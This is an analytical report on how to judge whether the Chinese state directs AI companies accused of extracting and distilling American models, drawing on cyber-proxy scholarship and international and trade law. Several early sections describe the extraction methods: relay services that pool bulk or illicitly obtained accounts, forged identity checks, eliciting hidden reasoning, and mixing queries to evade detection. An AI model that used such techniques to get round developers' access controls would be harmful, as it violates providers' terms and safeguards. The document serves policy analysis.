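# How to Establish Whether a State Directs a Private AI Firm, Including in Model Extraction and Theft

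## Copied AI models and the question of who is behind them

State direction of a private company means that a government ordered, assigned or commissioned something the company did. In artificial intelligence, the question of state direction has come up mostly over copying. American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accuse Chinese AI companies of training their models partly on the answers of American models. US government agencies have made the same accusation, and it often comes with a suggestion that the Chinese government directs the companies. Establishing whether it does requires some knowledge of how the copying works and who gains from it.

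### Distillation, extraction and theft

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The training adjusts the student's internal numbers until it tends to produce answers like the teacher's. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and could reuse them as often as they liked without going back to OpenAI. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

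Distillation is not improper by itself. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told senators that Google researchers developed the original form of the technique in 2015, that the company now distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics routinely distil commercial models too (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The industry largely accepts distillation as long as the student model does not compete with the teacher model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both include a limit of that kind in their terms.

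Model extraction means obtaining a model's capabilities by querying it at scale against its owner's terms, and unauthorised distillation is its main form. The extractor uses the same interface as any paying customer and keeps the responses. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare this to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's famous dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. Besides plain answers, extractors ask for ranked pairs of responses, have the model grade data they already hold, and try to make it write out its reasoning, which developers usually show only in summary. The restaurant comparison slightly overstates what the method can do, because all of this is material for one part of a long training process and, as Toner puts it, distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

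Model theft means taking the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code or the trade secrets themselves, by hacking or through an insider. The weights of a leading model fill a file of probably several terabytes, and a thief who gets that file can run and modify the model. A valuable training method may be short enough to state in a sentence, so a researcher who changes jobs can take it along from memory. Toner lists past thefts, including a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging and Linwei Ding's taking of files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Extraction also differs legally from theft. It is primarily a breach of contract, and lawyers have not settled whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets.

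### Relay services

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China. Chinese users who want them turn to relay services, known in China as "transfer stations", which pass requests to a US model and hide who sent them. One operator explained the method in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). The reseller registers or buys ChatGPT and Claude accounts in bulk, pools them, sets up a relay server abroad, and sells access to the pool at far below the official price. Another operator put the cost of starting up at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan and had seen competitors charge 3 percent of the official rate. This operator reckoned that a seller charging less than about a tenth of the official rate is almost certainly getting accounts by illicit means.

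TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found relay services selling openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business. Where a US company demands proof of identity, intermediaries forge it or travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who will pass the check in person, Lawfare reported. Larger networks are harder to shut down. Wildeford and Bearman describe one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated requests.

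### Why a company would copy without an order

Leading AI models are expensive to develop. Wildeford and Bearman cite data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A competitor that trains on their models' outputs skips part of that work. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the US agencies accusing the Chinese companies describe the gain as less time and lower costs.

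A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to copy models. US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced processors, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying appeals to developers short of computing power because they can get repeated use out of one expensive query. The *Just Security* article stresses that companies have risked little by copying models, since they may lose some accounts but replace them within hours.

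Sources disagree about how much copying helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner doubts that it is the primary factor. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions, concede that another model's outputs can interact badly with a company's own training and do not always improve the result. This dispute matters less for the question of motive, because even a modest gain is worth having when access costs a few percent of the list price and nobody goes to jail for buying it.

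The Chinese government also has its own reasons to favor distillation. It promotes the method as a way to make AI cheap enough for the country's factories, and because distillation requires fewer chips, it weakens the effect of American chip controls. Since company and government interests align, a company that copies models would behave much the same whether or not an official had told it to.

### Copying, company, government

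In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed extraction attempts, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless and distillation a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July it had already said that many US companies distil Chinese models, in a statement translated as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The state's role is the least documented part of the dispute. The three agencies specified which company targeted which model, but on the state's role they wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese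 government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the agencies alleged awareness, not direction, and qualified even that with "likely".

Three questions run through this dispute, and people often treat them as one:

- Was the model copied?
- Which company did it?
- Did a government order it?

Evidence that one model learned from another does not establish who trained it. In the Shanghai experiment, a university trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from o1, an American model. An investigator who found traces of o1 in that version and blamed Alibaba would have been wrong, even though Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to train smaller Qwen models in a separate paper of April 2025.

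Relay services make it even harder to trace copying to a particular company. Lawfare notes that their customers include professors, students, software developers, hobbyists and other resellers, so a large number of requests from a relay service does not establish that an AI company is behind them. A company may also train on Claude's answers without ever querying Claude, by buying records of other people's conversations with it. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relay services keep their users' data and sell it to model makers for training. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told 中国新闻周刊 that sellers bundle whole conversations, especially programming sessions that include the code and reasoning.

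The inference can also fail in the other direction. Proof that a company harvested millions of answers does not establish how much of its finished product came from them. Moonshot, for example, denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Even if the evidence identifies the company and shows that it copied the model, it does not show that the government ordered the copying, because commercial reasons would have been enough to motivate it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This is weak evidence against a government order, because officials who wanted a particular foreign model copied would be unlikely to publish the instruction.

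Evidence about the state can also be accurate without showing that the state directed a firm. In August 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military and security-linked researchers distilled AI models, several of them American. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes one case in which members of an army intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. In that case a state body did the copying itself. The papers show that parts of the Chinese military value the outputs of American models, but not whether anyone instructed Moonshot or MiniMax. Just Security cites military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but these do not establish state direction either, since an army can buy a product without having dictated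 how it was made.

Official action against relay services also does little to prove Beijing's case. Shanghai police held one operator for 37 days over illegally obtained model access. But the State Security warning focused on leaked data, malicious code and cheap models sold as expensive ones, which all harm the services' Chinese users. A government could police those harms while welcoming what the country's AI companies learn.

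Headlines tend to skip these steps. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) opens with an accusation against China, but the memo it reports on refers to "foreign entities". The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names China as the thief, but the article attributes the conduct to six companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of forcibly linking corporate activity to the Chinese government and military. Their article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the complaint, but the two headlines give his complaint some support.

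### What depends on the government's role

Most of the American penalties under discussion do not require proof that a state ordered the conduct. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to that company, if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already appears to meet that test, and proposes emergency economic sanctions as the next step, also based on the companies' conduct. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies depends on a company's ties to the state, but listing does not require showing that the state ordered a particular act. The state's role can matter more directly in criminal law, because one offence in the Economic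 Espionage Act covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

Whether a penalty will work depends a good deal on who is behind the copying. The *Just Security* plan raises the pressure in stages and offers relief to companies that stop extracting and dismantle their fraudulent accounts. A company that copied for profit can weigh that offer, but one acting on a ministry's instructions may not be free to accept it. In that case, the penalties would have to put pressure on the ministry itself.

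Diplomats face a similar choice between treating Beijing as the companies' regulator and treating it as the party responsible. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials took the first approach when they raised the collection of model outputs with Chinese regulators. The regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing concrete. If Beijing had ordered the extraction, the US officials were asking the party responsible to investigate itself. Wrongly accusing Beijing also carries risks. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any action on Chinese companies, and Just Security expects the most consequential ones to be export controls on critical minerals.

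The White House has so far tried to separate distillation from its abuse. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praises legitimate distillation and condemns the large-scale, covert kind, while the administration continues to back open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department has taken its case abroad in a cable that names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The cable, quoted by Shepparton News, warns that models built this way seem to match the originals on select benchmarks without their full performance, and that the campaigns strip out security protocols. A buyer can test for those defects no matter who ordered the copying. But a buyer who learns that a government directs the supplier must also worry about what else that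 government might tell the supplier to do, for instance with customers' data, and no benchmark can settle that. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

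## Stating exactly what is claimed about the state's role

Nobody can check the claim that Beijing is "behind" the copying until it specifies a company, an act, a state body and the relation between them. "China directs Moonshot" specifies a company and a relation, but not an act or a particular state body. An invented example with all four is "an official at the industry ministry told the company in March 2025 to train its next model on GPT-4o's answers." An investigator knows what would prove or refute that claim.

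Claims about a state's role are usually vaguest about the relationship between the state and the firm. In an issue brief on Russia's hackers, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises policymakers to specify each actor's relationship with the state, if any, and to fit their response to it. Most of the terms for describing these relationships come from research on cyberattacks.

### Two scales built for hackers

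The older scale comes from Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012). Healey thought that analysts suffered from "attribution fixation", the belief that they could not judge which nation was behind an attack until forensic work had identified the attacking machines. Such work rarely succeeded, and "who is to blame?" can matter more to a policymaker than "who did it?". Healey therefore started from the nation and graded its responsibility in ten steps. The lowest step describes a government that forbids an attack and helps to stop it, and the highest describes one whose own forces attack together with private hackers.

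*Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three relations between a state and the private groups it benefits from, and *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) describes them in detail. In delegation, the state gives a private group a task and keeps tight control, as the US military's Cyber Command does with its contractors. In orchestration, the state gives money, training or other support to a group that already shares its aims, and controls it less tightly. Iran's Revolutionary Guards did this with hackers who had their own political motives. The loosest relation is "sanctioning", in the sense of permitting, where the state knows what a group is doing and does not stop it. The Russian government did this in 2007, when a pro-Russian youth movement cut Estonians off from bank accounts, newspapers and government websites.

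Maurer counts all three kinds of group as proxies, including those that a state only tolerates. Most readers would take "proxy" to mean someone who acts on another's behalf, so calling a company a "Chinese proxy" could mislead them even if it is correct in Maurer's sense.

For AI companies, an analyst can condense Healey's and Maurer's scales into five degrees: state-conducted, state-directed, state-encouraged, state-tolerated and state-unaware. The match is rough because Healey graded blame and Maurer described relationships, while the five degrees describe how a particular act came about.

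| Healey's step | The government's part | Maurer's relation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | None | None |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it and cannot | None | None |
| Ignored | Knows and chooses not to act | Sanctioning | Tolerated |
| Encouraged | Urges private attackers on as a policy | Orchestration | Encouraged |
| Shaped | Gives private attackers some support | Orchestration | Encouraged |
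| Coordinated | Suggests operational details | Orchestration | Encouraged or directed |
| Ordered | Tells private attackers to act for it | Delegation | Directed |
| Rogue-conducted | Its own staff attack without authority | None | Conducted |
| Executed | Its own forces attack under its control | None | Conducted |
| Integrated | Its own forces and private attackers work together | Delegation, in part | Conducted and directed |

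The table has no row for the degree "state-unaware." Healey wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory whoever carried them out, and Maurer counts a group as a proxy only if the state knows about it. But an AI company can copy a model without any official hearing of it. The table also has two rows that match no degree. A government that tries to stop the copying and fails is not tolerating it, and an analyst who finds such a case should say that the government tried and failed.

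### The five degrees

An act is state-conducted if the people who did it work for a state body and did it as part of that work. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the clearest AI example, military distillation. An act can be state-conducted even if the leadership did not approve it or know about it, since a laboratory may pick its own methods. Healey kept a separate step for officials who act without authority.

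For an act to be state-directed, a state body must have asked a private company for it, and the company must have acted on the request. The request can be a decree, a contract or a phone call. If a security ministry paid an AI company to reproduce Claude's skill at finding software flaws, and specified that the training data should come from Claude, that would be state-directed extraction. If the ministry asked only for a model that finds software flaws, and the company decided to copy Claude, the state would have directed the product but not the extraction. This example is invented because neither the US agencies nor Reuters has described a real one among the six companies in the September advisory.

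An act is state-encouraged if the company itself decided to do it, knowing that officials rewarded or promoted it. The Chinese documents that promote distillation are encouragement of this kind. If a company distils its own large model into a small one to win a factory grant, that act is state-encouraged. The classification is less clear if the company uses Claude as the teacher to win the same grant. If officials never ask where the training data came from, they have encouraged distillation and made extraction more profitable, but they have not promoted extraction itself.

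An act is state-tolerated if officials knew of it, could have stopped it and did not. The September advisory comes close to alleging this about the six companies, since the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware. The Ministry of State Security's June warning shows that the ministry knew relay services were selling conversations to model makers, but not that it knew which model makers were buying them.

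State-unaware means that no official in a position to act knew what the company was doing. A start-up might buy a bundle of recorded Claude conversations from a relay service, train on it and tell nobody. This is plausible for a small company and for the early campaigns. It became much harder to believe of the companies that American developers accused by name in 2026, because from then on any official who followed the news knew of the allegation. The degree of state involvement can therefore change while the company's conduct stays the same, so a claim about it needs a date.

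The claim also needs to be about a specific act, because one company can have several relationships with a state at once. US prosecutors described the North Korean company Chosun Expo as a government front whose employees hacked for the state, watched by a political attaché. The company also sold ordinary programming work to private clients, as Mannan notes. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, finds a less extreme mix in the United States, where security companies work for the government under contract but have also hesitated to publish reports on American and European hacking groups without any contract requiring this. An AI company could likewise build one system on an army's orders and copy Claude for its own reasons.

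### Why a state might leave the order unspoken

Anyone who gets another person to do a job has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal wants a result, but the agent has its own interests and does much of the work out of the principal's sight. Mannan describes how this goes wrong for states that use hackers, who may take more risks than the state expected or grow beyond its control.

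States can reduce the problem by screening their agents, monitoring them and making them compete with each other. Cyber Command does much of this. Its contractors' employees must be US citizens with top-secret clearance, they may not work remotely, and some sit in the same building as their government counterparts. Those who break the rules face civil penalties or arrest. But this kind of control requires contact, which leaves behind contracts, payments, minutes and witnesses.

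A government that does not state its wishes leaves much less evidence for investigators to find. It is also harder to hold legally responsible, because international law attributes a private group's acts to a state only if the state has a high degree of control over the group. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, lists this legal advantage among the reasons cyber proxies appeal to Russia. Tolerating a group's acts also does less diplomatic damage than actively supporting them.

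A state has less control over a company that has to guess what officials want. Weber reports two reasons Maurer gives for states to keep tighter control over their proxies: to manage escalation and to stop capabilities from spreading. Both apply to AI. A company left to guess may pursue the capabilities that sell best and ignore the ones the army needs. It may copy so clumsily that it provokes sanctions on the whole industry, or publish the finished model for anyone to download, including foreign armies.

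The absence of any known order is more consistent with a general wish on the government's part than with a detailed one. A government that wants strong domestic models has no need to tell companies so, because they want the same thing, but it does have to tell somebody if it needs a specific capability of a specific American model by a certain date. An investigator looking for direction should therefore start with acts whose details make little commercial sense.

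There is some reason to expect more direction from Beijing now than twenty years ago. According to Weber's summary, Maurer describes China as moving from sanctioning its hackers under Jiang Zemin to orchestrating them under Hu Jintao and delegating to them under Xi Jinping, although Maurer treats delegation as partly an aspiration. That history concerns patriotic hackers and militias, which, unlike an AI developer, did not have customers and investors to please. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, concludes that states are likely to have backed an attack only under much narrower conditions than people generally think.

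### How pressure works without an order

Governments can strongly influence companies without giving them orders. A national plan sets a goal, such as the wide use of AI in factories. City and provincial officials, who want to be seen meeting it, offer companies grants, cheap computing and public contracts. Companies then do more of whatever attracts this support. No official needs to mention Claude, and they may never learn how a company built such a good model for so little money.

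Licences work differently, because officials can withhold them. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to clear it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An official who can delay a launch also has influence over the company in other matters, even without mentioning the licence.

Informal guidance is harder to trace. Officials call a company or invite its managers to a meeting, and say what they would like to see. Chinese financial regulators have long done this, and the practice is known as "window guidance". Even if nobody writes anything down, such a conversation amounts to direction when the official names the act and the company has good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. "Get it from Claude" would be direction, but "We hope you will catch up with Claude by October" sets a goal and leaves the method to the company,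 so an extraction campaign that followed would be encouraged at most.

Fear can lead a company to do what it thinks officials want, even if no official has spoken to it. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators in public. Other executives could infer that displeasing officials was risky. But a company that acts on a guess about what officials want is not following an order, and the guess may be wrong.

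These levers, often cited as evidence that Beijing directs its AI companies, are better evidence that it tolerates what they do. A government that can delay a company's products and frighten its managers could probably also make the company stop extracting, so if the government knows about the extraction and does nothing, its inaction looks like a choice. The existence of these levers does not show whether the government ever used them to start the extraction.

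### The counterfactual test

One question helps to separate direction from the lower degrees: would the company have done this act if the state had not wanted it?

The answer depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. The act should be defined narrowly, such as "collected Claude's coding answers in late 2025" rather than "became a leading AI company". The analyst then asks whether the firm would still have done it if the state had not wanted it to, with everything else unchanged, including the chip shortage, the low price of access and past subsidies. Removing decades of industrial policy as well would make the test useless, because half of China's technology companies might then not exist, and everything they did would count as the state's doing.

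For the six companies, the test mostly points to commercial motives. The capabilities that the US agencies list as targets include software engineering, customer-service dialogue and creative writing, all of which a developer with paying users would want. The result would be different if a company had spent heavily on a capability with no commercial market and one obvious military customer. The test can also give different results for parts of the same campaign. For example, a company might have copied Claude's coding ability anyway but copied another skill only because an official asked.

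Comparing the six with developers whose governments take no interest in copying would help. The Chinese Commerce Ministry points out that American companies distil Chinese models, but many Chinese models come with licences that allow this. This comparison therefore shows that distillation is commercially attractive, but it is little evidence of who would break a rival's terms to do it.

The test can miss state direction when the company was already willing to act. Suppose a ministry orders a campaign that the company was about to start anyway. The company would have acted without the order, but if it accepted the order and carried it out, the state directed the act. A documented order therefore takes precedence over the test, which then measures only how much difference the order made. Without such a document, finding that the company would have acted for commercial reasons anyway does not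 rule out state direction.

Timing is also a useful check, because a request has to come before the act. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, documents government uses of Chinese models clustering in 2025 and 2026. By then DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had brought China close to the American frontier. That officials adopted a good model after its release does not show that they commissioned it. The report also finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

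### What the official labels claim

US agencies choose their labels with some care, and three advisories within thirteen months used three different ones.

In August 2025 the NSA announced an advisory, issued with agencies from twelve other countries, about hackers "sponsored by the Chinese government" who had broken into telecommunications and other networks (NSA 2025). CISA called them "state-sponsored". In the counterterrorism literature, according to Maurer, that term covers groups under a state's effective or overall control, while "state-supported" covers those that merely receive help. The NSA's announcement gives a weaker ground, which is that the activity has links to three Chinese companies that provide cyber products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the army. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre placed the three in a wider commercial ecosystem of security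 companies, data brokers and hackers for hire. A supplier in such a market may sell a tool without anyone telling it which network to enter. The agencies may well have had better evidence of sponsorship than the announcement contains, but the supply relationship alone does not establish direction.

A year later, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) used the label "China-linked" for a hacking group it traced to a company in Nanjing that had business relationships with State Security units. Former soldiers in the group used their contacts to win contracts, and technical records indicated that government personnel in several parts of China had used its network for disguising internet traffic. This is more detail on state customers than the 2025 announcement gave, but the label is weaker. The agencies did not explain the choice,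 but the group also bought and sold hacking tools and access on freelance markets, and "linked" can cover its work for itself as well as for the state. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, nevertheless called QTFY a "state-sponsored threat group".

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, describes the six AI companies only as "China-based", which gives a location. Its one claim about the state is that the government probably knew, but what the government probably knew about changes from the six companies' extraction from American models, in the summary, to the Chinese AI sector's turn to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", in the section on attribution. It is easy to believe that Beijing knew its AI industry was distilling, because it promotes the technique. It is a bigger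 claim that Beijing knew of a particular campaign run through disguised accounts, and that would need separate evidence. Neither passage mentions an order, a payment or a decision to let the companies carry on, so even "state-tolerated" goes slightly further than the agencies did.

Journalists and politicians use looser phrases, which suggest a degree without committing the speaker to one:

- "China-backed" does not specify who gave the backing, or whether it went to the company or to the act. A company with a city investment fund among its shareholders is China-backed even if the fund's managers have never heard of distillation.
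- "State-adjacent" reports closeness of some sort, perhaps a former official on the board or a ministry among the customers. It leaves open whether that closeness had anything to do with the copying.
- "State-aligned" means that what the company does suits the government. Copying American models is profitable for the companies and useful to Beijing, so the phrase would fit all six of them under any of the degrees, including state-unaware.

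An analyst can replace one of these phrases with the fact it is based on. For example, a reader can check the statement "A city fund owns 5 percent of the company," and it does not imply that the fund's managers ordered anything.

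## Choosing the standard of proof for the decision at hand

How much an analyst has to prove about the state's role depends on the decision the analysis will inform. Another government would have to show that Chinese officials directed a company's extraction campaign to hold China legally responsible for it, but could stop selling the company chips without showing that any official had heard of the campaign. Decisions also require different degrees of certainty. An international court requires evidence that leaves little room for doubt, an American export official needs only reasonable cause for a belief, and intelligence agencies grade their confidence on their own scale.

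The table lists the main decisions that a claim about a Chinese AI company might support. "State-unaware" in the last column means the decision doesn't require a finding about the state's part in the copying.

| Decision | What has to be shown | Lowest sufficient degree |
|---|---|---|
| Hold China responsible for a company's extraction | Instructions, direction or control over that act, and a breach of an international obligation | State-directed |
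| Hold China responsible for failing to stop it | Knowledge, a failure to act, and harm to another state's legal rights | State-tolerated |
| Put an anti-subsidy duty on goods when the money came from a private body | A government entrusted or directed that body to provide it | State-directed (the funding, not the copying) |
| Put a company on the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US interests or may do so | State-unaware |
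| Put a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | A tie to the military, or a contribution to China's defence industry | State-unaware |
| Impose economic sanctions | A declared emergency, and conduct that the president's order describes | State-unaware, unless the order asks for more |
| Require a licence for chips in a foreign data centre | A large customer with its own or its parent's headquarters in China | State-unaware |
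| Close a customer's account | A breach of the developer's terms | State-unaware |

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The rules on when a state answers for somebody else's conduct are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them. They make a state responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and also breaches one of its international obligations. Four of the articles on attribution matter here:

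- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and armies. Whatever they do in that role is the state's act, even if the officials exceeded their authority. The Chinese army unit that used GPT-3.5's summaries to train a domestic model falls under this article.
- Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. It applies only while they are using that authority. If a law gave an AI company the power to censor, the company would act for the state when it censored, but not when it trained a model.
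- Article 8 covers private persons who in fact act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran became responsible in this way for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, which militants had begun and its leaders then endorsed.

Article 11 is of little use against Beijing because a government that denies the conduct has not adopted it. The Commerce Ministry defends distillation as a technique but rejects the charge against the companies, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander", according to Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

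That leaves Article 8 as the relevant rule for a private company. In its commentary, the commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so any one is enough, but it has to relate to the act in question. The commission adds that a state's ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's.

### Effective control and overall control

International judges have disagreed about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice set the stricter test in 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States. The US government had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. The court held that even this support did not make the contras' crimes acts of the United States, which would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes were committed.

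In 2007 the court applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica and found that Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serb army did not meet it. The judges looked for instructions or effective control in each operation, and they required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was genocide.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a looser view in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Its judges held that "overall control" of an organised military group is enough, because they did not want states to escape responsibility by working through private groups. A state has such control if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its general activity, and there is no need to prove that it ordered each act. The International Court replied in 2007 that this test makes states responsible for too much conduct that is not their own. It allowed that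 the test might still suit the question before the tribunal, which was whether the war in Bosnia counted as international.

Suppose a ministry had paid for an AI company's computers and helped to write its research plan. If the overall control test applied to companies, the state might be responsible for an extraction campaign that no official had mentioned. Under the effective control test, it would not be. Overall control is easier to prove in AI cases, where orders rarely come to light, but the tribunal meant it for groups organised like an army. For individuals and loose groups, it required specific instructions or later public approval. An AI company has a hierarchy but is not a militia, so effective control is the safer test. It also comes close to what "state-directed" means for a particular act.

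The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct towards the contras. Supporting them was unlawful intervention, and by giving them a manual on guerrilla warfare, the US government had encouraged them to break the laws of war. So a state can also be liable for encouragement, but only if the encouragement itself breaks a rule. No obvious rule forbids a government from recommending distillation to its factories.

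### Knowing about it and letting it happen

A state may also be responsible because it let others use its territory to do harm. The leading case, decided in 1949, concerned mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel that damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

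The judges found that Albania knew, but they refused to presume this merely because it controlled the territory. Since a victim can hardly collect evidence inside another country, they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. The US agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" would not meet that standard. A state's knowledge is also harder to infer with an AI company, because officials cannot see from outside what it trained its models on, whereas Albanian lookouts could see the whole channel from the shore.

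It is uncertain how far this duty extends to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts online. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard the duty as binding, but Britain said in 2021 that states' practice did not yet support a specific rule of that kind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of international law in cyberspace, treats the duty as binding but limits it to operations with serious consequences for the other state's rights. A company's loss of revenue to a cheaper rival probably would not meet that threshold.

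### Whether copying a model breaches international law at all

For extraction, showing that a state breached an international obligation may be harder than attributing the act to it. Extraction is mainly a breach of contract, and using false identity papers may also be a crime under national law. It is much less clear which international obligation China would breach if one of its ministries did the same.

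Sovereignty is usually the first rule considered. Britain denies that a separate rule protects sovereignty online, while France and others accept one. Those who accept it mostly apply it to operations that penetrate or damage systems or interfere with government functions, and a paid query leaves the server working as its owner intended. The ban on intervention does not fit either, because it requires coercion and copying a product coerces nobody. International law has no general ban on espionage, so it is uncertain whether even stealing a model by hacking breaks international law, although the break-in strengthens the sovereignty argument.

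The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on intellectual property comes closer. It obliges members to let companies protect secret commercial information from people who obtain it dishonestly, and its definition of dishonest practices includes breach of contract. China would breach this duty if it denied an American developer a legal remedy, but the copying alone would not be a breach. The developer would also have to show that answers it sold to thousands of customers were secret, though it would have a better argument about reasoning it deliberately hid.

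The commitment that fits best, a September 2015 agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, is not legally binding. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. Knowing support requires less than direction, so a government could break the promise by paying for an extraction campaign it had not ordered. But the two governments would first have to agree that buying answers under a false name is theft, which they dispute.

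The same difficulty arises when the state itself does the copying. Attributing the Chinese army's experiments to China doesn't require a control test, but attribution alone doesn't show that the experiments broke international law.

In practice Washington can usually do without such a finding. Its main legal effect would be to permit countermeasures, which are acts against the responsible state that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The US government considers export controls and sanctions lawful without one. But the UN experts' report of 2015 says that states should substantiate their accusations against each other, so a government that publicly accuses Beijing of directing a firm should have evidence, even if no court will ever examine it.

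### Inferring direction in trade law

Trade lawyers have more experience than most with inferring state direction when no order has been found. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a government can subsidise a company by "entrusting or directing" a private body to provide the money. Importing countries may then charge an extra duty on the subsidised goods.

The best-known dispute over those words concerned Hynix, a South Korean maker of DRAM, a type of computer memory. Hynix was close to collapse in 2000 and 2001, and its creditors, several of them private banks, kept it alive with new loans and easier terms. The US Commerce Department concluded that the Korean government had directed the banks to do this and imposed a 44 percent duty in 2003. The department had no general order to the banks as evidence, so it relied on the government's shares in some of them, its stated policy of saving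 Hynix, meetings between officials and creditors, and reports of pressure on banks that held back. A WTO panel assessed much of this evidence piece by piece and found it insufficient.

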